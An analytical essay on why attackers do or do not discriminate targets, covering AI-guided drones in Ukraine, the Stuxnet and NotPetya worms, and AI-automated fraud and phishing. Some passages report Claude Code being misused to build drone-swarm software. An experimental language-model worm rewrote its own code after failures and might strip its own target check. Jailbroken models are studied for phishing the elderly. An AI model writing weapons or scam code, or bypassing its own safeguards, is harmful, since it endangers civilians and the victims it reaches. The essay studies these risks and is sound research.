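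The enemy also keeps changing what the software has to recognise. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets can in theory shoot down drones without a human, which should be easier than attacking targets on the ground because there are few bystanders in the sky. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published in November 2026, the analyst Noah Sylvia reports that crews rarely if ever use this mode. Technicians and users called it immature and largely ineffective, because they lack good data and Russia keeps altering its drones. People still aim the turrets by remote control. The problem would be worse for a classifier that has to spare civilians, because soldiers who learned that drones ignore people in civilian clothes would have a reason to wear civilian clothes.

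Developers have to keep collecting pictures and retraining, so F in the operator's condition is not really a one-time cost. Most of this work would do little to help an army destroy more tanks. Civilians, usually on the other side of the front, would gain the most from it.

### The test near Chasiv Yar

At a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a test in which drones attacked whatever they found. By his account, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024 and switched them to what he called Terminator mode. The drones cut their radio links, searched the area and attacked on their own. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything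 it sees will be killed". The drones sent back no video, so nobody could watch. Piloted drones flew over later and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The only evidence is the account of one man, who sells drone technology. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to. Still, it would be odd for him to invent the story at an event hosted by his own government, which officially fields no weapons of this kind. Mako writes that, if the account is true, this is the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat.

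The drones in this test come close to a purely crude system. Any discrimination was in the choice of where to send them, presumably a stretch of front where the planners expected to find only Russian soldiers. Armies lay minefields on the same reasoning. Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the drones would have spared a resident who had stayed behind in a cellar and come out for water, or a soldier who tried to surrender.

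The test was also not much of a military success. CSIS says that guided drones with pilots take one or two per target, and at that rate ten drones should hit five to ten targets. These ten are known to have hit about three. The comparison is rough because there may have been little in the area to hit, and the piloted drones may not have seen all the damage. But one of the academics *New Scientist* asked similarly concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people in control. By all accounts, Ukraine did not repeat the mission.

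### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later *The New York Times* reported that AI alone had guided the drone. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage.

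According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), an operator programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a gas station, where its software was supposed to choose the exact point of impact. The developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded nearby.

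Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, explains why the investigators believe that no person was steering. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Inside the drones, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, so they could see stored pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of objects the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was one of its products, but said it does not sell them in Russia and cannot track each one through the resale market.

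This is good evidence that this type of drone can choose its own targets. A missing antenna alone could mean that a drone was flying to fixed coordinates, but then it would have little need for software that recognises propane tanks. The evidence about the drone that killed three people is weaker. Reporters photographed the remains of two other drones from the attack, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the fatal one. The investigators also all work for one side in the war.

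These three people died because a person chose a gas station in a city as the target and the drone then missed. The software was supposed to find the most explosive thing there, and if it had succeeded, the tanks would have blown up among the customers. Better recognition of civilians would probably not have saved anyone unless the operators had wanted to spare them. An autonomous drone can be discriminating enough to tell a propane tank from a car and still kill civilians indiscriminately.

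Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which an autonomous Russian drone caused civilian deaths. But Bondar had already written in an April 2026 study that Russia kept developing another drone, the V2U, despite civilian casualties. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after coming across a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Both statements can be true if those casualties were injuries or were less thoroughly documented. It is also unclear how autonomous those seven were, because V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems through which an operator could have intervened. Only those recovered that October and November had no communication equipment.

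### What has held autonomous attacks back

Ukraine requires a person to make the final decision, but the exact scope of this rule is unclear. Mako describes it as a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, this would outlaw the lock-on modules that Ukrainian forces buy by the thousand. Tom's Hardware describes it as a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in that stage, which fits what the army does. Ukrainian law and policy did not define autonomous weapons when CSIS did its research.

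Officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing with defence companies how to relax the rule. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

Ukrainian commanders also have a selfish reason for caution, because software that cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one may kill the people who launched it. Suppose a drone searches a contested wood with 80 Russian and 20 Ukrainian soldiers in it. If it attacks people at random, about one in five of its victims will be Ukrainian. The operator's side suffers this loss, so it belongs in b, and it gives an army a strong reason to hold such a weapon back or pay for a better one. But an army can reduce the risk more cheaply by switching on the autonomous mode only beyond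 its own lines, which protects its soldiers but not the civilians who live there.

Ukraine also refuses to let its long-range drones pick their own targets because, according to the Kyiv Independent, they spend hours flying over civilians. The risk of hitting its own troops does not explain this refusal, since there are none in the Russian cities below. Ukraine's government may be acting on principle, or it may be thinking of the foreign governments that arm it. Either way, it has taken harm to Russian civilians into account, while Russia seems to have weighed harm to civilians differently.

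The technology has also been a limit. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, has warned that AI can make mistakes, though nearly all of the army's advanced weapons contain some AI. Azhnyuk thinks it was already possible in 2025 to demonstrate full autonomy as a one-off, but that mass deployment was still far off. Hardware for full autonomy also costs more. A computer like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs several times as much as a $70 lock-on module and could double the price of the cheapest Molniya.

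Drones that choose their own targets complicate the argument that crude systems are cheaper. Most drones now rely on a pilot to discriminate between targets, which adds nothing to the cost of their electronics. A drone that attacks on its own needs a better computer and is less discriminating, but it reduces the need for people and radio links. Ukraine has about a third of Russia's manpower, and Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy could multiply the country's FPV forces a hundredfold. As computers get cheaper and jamming gets worse, pilots will become the expensive part of the system, and armies will have more reason to do without them.

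### How the parts spread

In the summer of 2026 Russia began fitting AI guidance to the Gerbera, a plywood and foam drone that costs about $10,000. The Gerbera was originally a decoy, sent ahead of more valuable drones so that Ukrainian gunners would waste ammunition on it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* reports that the new version, called Seeker, has the same guidance as the Geran, Russia's $50,000 to $100,000 copy of the Shahed-136. On the Geran, an operator selects a truck or a locomotive from about a kilometre away, and the software keeps tracking it despite jamming. The Gerbera should work the same way, because Russia has standardised the parts.

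The upgrade shows how quickly a feature spreads once someone has paid to develop it. The small computer that runs the software costs tens of dollars, less than 1% of the price of the drone, though the costs of the software and the warhead are unknown. A working check for civilians could spread just as easily, since it too would be mostly software, but only to operators who wanted it. Ukraine's military intelligence says Russian units have orders to strike fuel stations and civilian vehicles near the front, including buses and passenger cars, and that the Gerbera Seeker is one of the drones meant for these strikes. If that is right, these operators would not want the check, because it would block strikes they have been ordered to make.

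AI is also making the software itself cheaper to write. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers misuse of its products that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes a chapter on conventional weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In one of the Russian cases, freelancers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test software for a swarm of FPV attack drones. They wanted the swarm to be fully autonomous, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026).

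Anthropic described an attempt to build such a swarm, but not evidence that one ever flew. The case does suggest that the necessary skills are becoming less scarce. Anthropic notes that improving conventional weapons has typically taken highly trained engineers. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). None of the weapons cases involved the company's strongest models.

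Cheaper programming lowers the cost of both crude and careful drones, but probably lowers it more for crude ones. A drone that attacks every person it sees needs little beyond code, a camera and a computer. One that spares civilians also needs labelled pictures and thousands of trials, and a programming assistant cannot run those trials. The group in Yemen that, according to The Next Web, used Claude Code in place of software engineers test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed.

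A RUSI paper sorted autonomous weapons into three classes and rated homemade ones the most likely to spread and the costliest the least likely. The homemade ones, which it called "minimum viable product" weapons, are within reach of armed groups. They are fragile, and a single one hardly matters to a modern army, but large numbers can cause trouble. "Military off the shelf" weapons are finished products that anyone with enough money can buy, including some armed groups. RUSI rated them slightly less likely to spread than homemade ones but more harmful when they do, and thought that will and ethics held them back more than technology did. "Boutique" weapons are very expensive systems built for a specific purpose, such as attacking part of a rival's strategic defences. RUSI considered them the most destabilising.

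The Molniya is hard to place in this scheme because it began as a homemade weapon and became a mass-produced military one within about two years, once a government decided to pay for it. The autonomous version that reached Zaporizhzhia had a homemade design and a commercial computer, and was built on a state's production lines.

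## Computer worms with and without a target check

A computer worm is a program that breaks into a machine, copies itself there and uses the copy to break into others. Its author pays to write it and to infect the first machine. After that, the victims supply the computers, electricity and network connections, so each further infection costs the author almost nothing. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) gives the example of WannaCry, which in 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

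Some worms carry a target check, which is code that determines whether the worm harms the machine it has reached. The check is copied along with the worm, so m in the operator's condition is close to zero, and the development cost F is spread over thousands of machines. But the operator also gains less from a check, because attacking the wrong computer doesn't use up a weapon the way attacking the wrong truck uses up an army's drone. The worm's author has a reason to add a check only if harming strangers would bring the author trouble, for instance by attracting investigators.

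### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm almost certainly built by the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Copies turned up on computers in Iran, Indonesia, India and the United States, but the only known physical damage was at Natanz. The worm compared the industrial equipment it found with a detailed description of the plant. According to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict edited by Jason Healey, its damaging code acted only on systems that perfectly matched the centrifuges there.

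Such a strict test produces almost no false positives, but it can easily miss the real target. Over the years, Iran changed details such as the number of centrifuges in a group. Langner, a German expert on industrial control systems, writes in *To kill a centrifuge* that those changes would have made the first version of the worm useless.

The attackers needed to know a lot about how the plant worked, and Langner thinks they could not have learned it from the plant's computers alone. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the sabotage, mostly because the attackers had to build a working copy of a group of centrifuges and test the attack on it with real uranium gas. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) puts the development time at five years. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that Stuxnet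 probably cost the attackers more than the defenders, though in another cost model the defenders spent seven dollars for every dollar the attackers spent.

None of these estimates gives a separate cost for the target check, but it was probably a small part of the total. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant to damage its centrifuges secretly, and once they had it, adding a check for a matching system took little extra work. Stuxnet's high cost is therefore poor evidence that discrimination is expensive.

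The attackers also had a selfish reason to spare other factories. Iran's centrifuges were an old design that often broke, and the attackers wanted Iran's engineers to keep blaming the equipment. Unexplained breakdowns elsewhere would have brought in investigators. The attackers' wish to stay hidden therefore made the benefit b large and bystanders safer.

The attackers later cared less about secrecy. Langner (2013) describes them as moving from "complex and stealthy to simple and crude". By crude he means easier to notice, since the later version still sabotaged only the plant's equipment. Someone had to carry the first version to the right computer, but the later one could spread by itself. Maschmeyer thinks it spread far beyond Natanz by accident. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost access to the people who carried in the first version, and adds that a self-spreading version could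 also have found secret nuclear sites. An antivirus company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010, which ended the operation.

It is unclear how much Stuxnet achieved. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* contrasts the possible loss of 1,000 centrifuges with Iran's statements that the damage was minor. Langner estimates that the worm delayed the nuclear programme by two years.

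The check protected other factories from Stuxnet itself, but not from imitations. Langner warned that Stuxnet's methods would work against other plants and that attackers would not need a state's resources to use them. An attacker who did not mind being discovered could avoid much of the cost by leaving out the disguise. Such an attacker would also have less reason to spare everyone else, since Stuxnet's makers did so mainly to avoid discovery.

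### NotPetya

The NotPetya worm struck on 27 June 2017. Western governments blame Russia, and researchers attribute the worm to Sandworm, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. The hackers hid it in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and it then spread by itself through the networks of the program's users. Infected computers displayed a fake ransom demand. No key to unlock the files existed, so the data were permanently lost.

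Choosing Ukrainian software was a rough way of aiming the worm at Ukraine, but once released, it had no check like Stuxnet's to limit the damage. Companies that do business in Ukraine often have networks that reach other countries, and the worm spread through them. Maschmeyer reports that it hit organisations in 65 countries, and that about a quarter of its targets were outside Ukraine. Those targets included the Danish shipping company Maersk and Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company. One security expert in Ukraine estimated that the worm disabled 500,000 computers in that country alone.

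According to Maschmeyer, NotPetya reduced Ukraine's 2017 GDP by about 0.5%. Ukraine's economy was then worth roughly $110 billion a year, so this comes to about $550 million. Guan and colleagues put the worldwide damage at over $10 billion. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so wide that most of the cost almost certainly fell outside Ukraine, the country the hackers were targeting.

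Some of the harm also fell on Russia. Besides the attack on Rosneft, the United States imposed sanctions, and in 2020 it charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The sanctions and charges count as penalties (qS) in the operator's condition, but they came long after the worm had done its damage, and an American indictment has little effect on an officer who stays in Russia.

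In October 2017 the same group released BadRabbit, which shared most of NotPetya's code, so comparing the two is close to a fair test. Victims had to click on a fake software update to install BadRabbit, and its makers could reverse the encryption. It hit only about 200 targets and did little lasting harm. American sanctions cannot explain the restraint, because they came the following year.

BadRabbit was more limited than NotPetya, but it was not clearly better at choosing targets. Limiting the number of victims can protect most bystanders even if the worm doesn't distinguish them from targets. About 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia. One forensic analysis suggests that the fake update was partly a decoy, because the hackers already had access to the Ukrainian infrastructure they wanted to attack. If so, they used the other victims, many of them Russian, as cover.

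### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that covert cyber operations force attackers to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on the time from the start of the work to the effect. Intensity covers how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control covers both the system the attackers have entered and the effects of interfering with it.

These goals conflict because hackers work secretly inside systems that other people designed. Learning how such a system behaves takes time, and attackers who hurry make mistakes. Entering more machines makes discovery more likely, and victims who notice the malware can remove it. An operation can do well on one or two of the three goals, but doing well on all of them takes exceptional skill and luck.

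Maschmeyer's main evidence is five operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. The table adds Stuxnet.

| Operation | Time to develop | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 5 years | Damage confined to Natanz, extent disputed |
| Ukrainian election computers, 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours, election unaffected |
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power, for up to six hours |
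| Ukrainian power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting data loss, organisations hit in 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets, little lasting harm |

Stuxnet's makers gave up speed. They controlled where the worm did damage, though not where it spread, and kept the damage mild enough to pass for ordinary wear. NotPetya's makers worked quickly and did enormous damage, but lost control of the malware. Investigators concluded that they had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities". The Morris worm went wrong in a similar way in 1988. Its author meant it to map the early internet harmlessly, but its copies used so much network capacity that they caused widespread disruption.

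The pattern in the table is imperfect. The 2016 attack on the power grid took longer than any of the other four operations against Ukraine, yet it had a smaller effect than the 2015 attack. Maschmeyer still counts it as more intense because the software could in theory have caused physical damage, but counting what an attack might have done makes the theory harder to disprove. The comparison between NotPetya and BadRabbit is also imperfect, because work on BadRabbit seems to have begun around September 2016, about three months before work on NotPetya, so the hackers cannot have spent all of BadRabbit's extra development time correcting NotPetya's faults.

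Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors and so underrated what cyber operations can achieve. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that such operations become less attractive as a state's goals become more important and urgent. They disagree mainly about how useful these attacks are to states. Their disagreement is compatible with the narrower point that controlling an attack takes time, so an attacker in a hurry will be tempted to do without that control.

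US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, usually accepts the delay. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the command favours control and intensity over speed, so operations that could help within hours take weeks or months. The article calls for a faster force in which lower-ranking people can make more of the decisions, so even an operator that values control can come under pressure to give some of it up.

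Some limits take much less time to add. Criminals have written ransomware that spares computers in certain countries, and a rough check of that kind might have protected Rosneft. Russia had an interest in protecting its own oil company, so the omission looks more like a miscalculation than a deliberate choice to save time. The hackers had no comparable reason to spare victims such as Maersk, however little work a check would have taken.

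### A worm that works out its own attacks

WannaCry and NotPetya used attack methods chosen in advance. A patch for the flaw they both exploited had been available for months, and patched machines were safe from attacks through that flaw. In June 2026 Guan and colleagues published an experiment in which a worm used a language model to work out a different attack for each machine.

The model dated from 2025 and was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. It was small enough to run on one powerful graphics processor. The researchers used it as published, without the changes some people make to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. No AI company can cut off a worm that runs its own copy of a model. The worm can also run the model on its victims' processors, so each new infection costs its author nothing.

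The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Nobody helped it after the start. On average it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. That is 70% and 62% of the network. (The paper's figure of 73.8% for the machines exploited matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities, rather than of the 33 machines.)

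Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but failures mattered little because other copies could try again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.56³, or about 82%. Real attempts are not independent, since some machines are harder to enter than others, but repeated attempts can still make up for a low success rate.

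The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model's training ended. The researchers planted such flaws on three extra machines. The worm read public information about them and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Organisations that take months to install patches would be in more danger from a worm that can use a newly published flaw within days.

The network was deliberately vulnerable. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, none ran defensive software, and each could reach all the others. The researchers also did not build the worm to hide. The results are therefore weak evidence of how far it would get in a well-defended company. For the main runs, the researchers supplied the processors that ran the model. In a separate test, the worm set up the model and a copy of itself on a captured machine in about 69% of 32 attempts.

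The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half of this small network because the model had to work through hundreds of steps for each machine. Defenders would have more time to react than they had with WannaCry, although faster processors and better models will shorten the delay.

Skilled teams have long been able to tailor an attack to a particular system, but this is expensive, so they have concentrated on valuable targets. Ordinary worms are cheap but can enter only machines with the flaws their writers expected. Guan and colleagues argue that AI removes this trade-off. In Maschmeyer's terms, AI could let attackers reach more machines with less preparation, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would give them more control.

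### Whether to attack

The worm in the experiment could tailor an attack to each machine with little effort, but it did not check whether it should attack that machine. The stated aim was to compromise as many machines as possible, so every machine the worm could reach was a target. It would have treated a hospital's computer and a weapons laboratory's the same way, except for the method it used to break in.

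The limits came from the researchers, who built in a safeguard against accidentally running the worm outside the laboratory and surrounded the virtual machines with barriers that blocked traffic to the outside world. They did not trust any protection inside a virtual machine, because the worm could change it. Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed.

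A target check inside such a worm could have the same weakness. Stuxnet's check was fixed code in a program that did not rewrite itself. A worm that edits itself to get past obstacles might also remove or bypass its own check, especially if its instructions reward spreading. This is speculation, since the experiment did not include a target check, but an author who wanted one would have to test for this weakness.

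Otherwise, the same ability could make a check take much less work. To break into a machine, the worm already finds out what software the machine runs and what it is used for, and some of this information also shows who owns it. The model makes hundreds of calculations for each target, so one more to decide whether to go ahead would add very little to m. F might also fall, because an author could describe the intended victims in ordinary words instead of writing an exact technical test.

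The judgements would still have to be very accurate. Suppose a worm reaches 100,000 machines, of which 500 belong to the organisation its author wants to attack, and the model judges 99% of machines correctly. It attacks 495 of the right machines and 995 of the wrong ones, so about two-thirds of its attacks hit the wrong machine. Stuxnet avoided this problem because its target used unusual equipment, but an office computer in a defence ministry may look much like one in a hospital.

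Even a worm that correctly identifies its target may harm others. A foreign ministry's mail server may also carry the health ministry's messages, and a worm that examines only the server may not discover this. Hospital computers could carry a machine-readable mark, a digital version of the red cross, that a worm could easily check. But an army could put the same mark on its own computers, and the mark would not stop an attacker who did not care about hospitals.

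States that want to stay hidden are the most likely to want a target check. Guan and colleagues suggest that states could combine adaptive attacks with "target discrimination" to gain lasting access to selected systems on a large scale. The check would help such a state for the same reason it helped Stuxnet's makers, because each unnecessary victim is another chance of discovery. Armed forces that expect to be held responsible for civilian damage might also want one, as might criminals who fear the police in their own country.

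An extortionist has less reason to want a target check, because attacking each additional victim takes almost no effort and might bring in a payment. For someone who wants to cause as much disruption as possible, b is negative.

A target check that is easy to build could also lead to more attacks, as accurate bombs can, because a state that trusts its worm to spare bystanders may release it more readily. Easier tailoring would also widen the choice of targets, because a small company that was never worth a week of a skilled team's time could become worth attacking once a worm does the work on other people's computers.

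## Mass fraud and the cost of a wasted approach

A worm's author loses almost nothing when the worm enters the wrong computer. Scammers, by contrast, have traditionally had a selfish reason to be choosy, because they could spend days exchanging emails with someone who never pays. That reason weakens as software takes over the conversation.

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines a scam that begins with an email offering a share of a fortune to anyone who first pays some fees. In one online collection of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that naming Nigeria helps the scammer, even though many people associate the country with exactly this fraud. Sending the first email to another million people costs almost nothing, but someone has to handle the long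 correspondence after each reply by hand. A ridiculous story puts off the people who would otherwise reply, grow suspicious and drop out before paying.

### When it pays to be choosy

Herley treats the scammer's problem as one of classification, like the mail filter's. Suppose a scammer can reach N people, of whom a share d would pay if pursued. The scammer pursues a share t of these payers and a share f of everyone else. Each payer brings a net gain of G, and each wasted approach costs C. Then

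profit = N[d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

The first term is the money from people who pay, and the second is the cost of the false positives. A scammer who loosens the filter to raise t, without learning more about people, also raises f.

To find the best threshold, suppose the scammer thinks a particular person will pay with probability p. Pursuing that person is worthwhile on average if p·G is greater than (1 − p)·C, which rearranges to

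p > C/(G + C)

If G is $2,000 and C is $20, the scammer should pursue anyone with more than about a 1% chance of paying. If C falls to $0.50, a chance of one in 4,000 is enough. Herley expresses the same result in terms of the whole population. Loosening the filter a little raises t by Δt and f by Δf, and this is worthwhile as long as

Δt/Δf > [(1 − d)/d] × (C/G)

The left side shrinks as the filter loosens because the scammer has already pursued the best prospects. A lower C reduces the right side, so the scammer can loosen the filter further before the two sides become equal.

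The table uses invented numbers: a million people, one in 10,000 of whom would pay, and a gain of $2,000 from each payer. In the bottom row, the scammer pursues everyone.

| Filter | Payers pursued | Others pursued | Profit at C = $20 | Profit at C = $0.50 | Profit at C = $0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (t = 0.3, f = 0.0001) | 30 | about 100 | $58,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Loose (t = 0.9, f = 0.01) | 90 | about 10,000 | −$20,000 | $175,000 | $180,000 |
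| None (t = 1, f = 1) | 100 | about 1,000,000 | −$19.8 million | −$300,000 | $195,000 |

The loose filter becomes more profitable than the strict one once a wasted approach costs less than about $12. Below about two cents, using no filter is the most profitable. A filter benefits the operator only by preventing wasted approaches, so its benefit disappears as those approaches become cheaper.

A high cost per attempt (C) also keeps out people with little money. In one of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. A scammer who starts with $10,000 can make 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At half a cent each, 500 attempts would cost $2.50.

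Herley assumed that the people who answer such emails are the most gullible. The security blog flyingpenguin, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, objects that the victims have mostly been well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. The formula still holds if he was wrong about this, because it requires only that people who answer an odd email are more likely to pay than people who would answer a plausible one. But Herley's evidence, a model and a count of countries, shows only that an implausible email can be profitable, not that scammers mention Nigeria for this reason. Some may have copied emails that had worked before.

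### What a conversation costs now

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) measured the price of an automated scam conversation. Squire, of the security company F-Secure, had ten language models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same models played four kinds of buyer, from trusting to wary. In 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), the buyer paid before receiving anything, usually by the third exchange.

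Including failed conversations, the seller's side cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the models and about 13 cents with the most expensive one that got any payments. The fee was $70, or $35 in advance if the buyer hesitated. For comparison, ten minutes of a person's time at $3 an hour costs 50 cents.

The success rate is weak evidence of how real people would behave. The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, and they knew they were in a simulation. The wariest buyer, who wanted to know who the seller was, paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The cost estimate is more reliable, although it covers only the conversation. A real scammer also needs an account that stays open and a way to move the money. People who don't pay can add to the cost of keeping an account open, since someone who recognises the scam may report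 the account.

People were still cheaper than software for longer scams in 2025. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from operations in Southeast Asia that befriend or court people for weeks, then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Most were low-level workers, many of them victims of trafficking.

These operations are highly selective. Workers have to find out a new contact's job, city, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust, so the hours they spent on poor targets were a large part of the cost.

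All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Some operations were testing software that let one worker chat with several targets at once. None of the insiders described a fully automated scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were cheaper than access to a model. The syndicates' C was low because it left out the harm to the people forced to do the work.

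Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI system. Each partner then asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI system persuaded 46%, and the human partners persuaded 18%. The sample was tiny, and the two partners recommended different apps. The humans were also university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. Still, the result doesn't suggest that automation would make the conversations less persuasive.

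Cheap conversations also weaken one of the defences Herley proposed, flooding scammers with decoys who seem promising but never pay. Volunteers known as scambaiters already did this by hand, and language models can now do it on a larger scale. *Send to which account?* (2025) analyses 2,638 exchanges between such a system and human scammers. Each exchange wastes a person's time, but if the scammer's side is automated too, a million conversations with decoys at half a cent each would cost only $5,000. Decoys might still be useful for collecting information about scammers, and *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models how long that could last as scammers adapt.

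### How much fraud involves AI

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of this, or about 4%. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. The FBI writes that investment scammers use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient.

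AI's true share of fraud is probably higher than reported, because someone who has chatted with a machine may never find out. AI-related losses were only about 7% of all reported investment losses. The FBI takes this as a sign that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. But a complaint that mentions AI does not prove that the fraud depended on it. The FBI first reported AI as a separate category in 2025, so its figures cannot yet show a trend.

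The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. One would expect a lower figure if AI had mainly multiplied small, crude scams. But AI-related complaints may undercount these scams, because people who lose $35 on patio furniture seldom report it to the FBI, and a well-written message is harder to recognise as AI than a fake video of a celebrity.

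Other totals vary widely. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and mentions estimates of more than $500 billion a year. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, including unreported losses, and that $6.3 billion of this came from AI-enabled fraud. Both of the federation's figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation built its estimate on the FBI's data, so it is not independent evidence of AI's share.

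Victims bear most of these losses. In 2023, when customers of three large American banks were tricked into authorising a payment through the Zelle service, the banks reimbursed them only 12% of the time, according to a Senate investigation cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*.

### Personal messages for everyone

Cheap conversations favour crude, widespread fraud, but AI also makes it cheaper to target particular people. In his 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley distinguished attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach from attacks that require work on each person. Sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's report on the paper, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*. An attacker who studies each victim reaches far fewer people and has to make more from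 each, so they look for people who are visibly much richer than average and ignore almost everyone else. Herley thought this helped explain why so many people with poor security never come to harm.

The FBI's figures for 2025 fit this pattern. Phishing and spoofing, which criminals usually send out in bulk, led to 191,561 complaints with an average loss of about $1,100. Business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment, led to 24,768 complaints with an average loss of about $123,000. (Phishing is often the first step in another crime, so its own total understates the damage.)

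Most people are protected from targeted scams because they aren't worth the effort, and AI could remove that protection. Suppose it costs $200 to research someone and write a convincing message, and 2% of these attempts succeed. The scammer then breaks even only if each success brings in $10,000. If a model does the same work for $0.50, the break-even amount falls to $25, and almost anyone with a bank account becomes a possible target. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) predicts this kind of change across cybercrime. In its demonstration, a model searched emails from the energy company Enron and, without help, found evidence of an executive's affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

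Experiments suggest that automated phishing messages can be as effective as ones written by people. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% clicked on the link in a generic email, compared with 54% for both emails personalised by a model and emails written by human experts. Most of the gain therefore came from the personal details, which the model could supply without an expert's time.

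*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a later trial in which AI-written emails deceived about 11% of 108 older volunteers. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. The rate is lower than the earlier 54%, but the two are not comparable because both the people and the emails were different.

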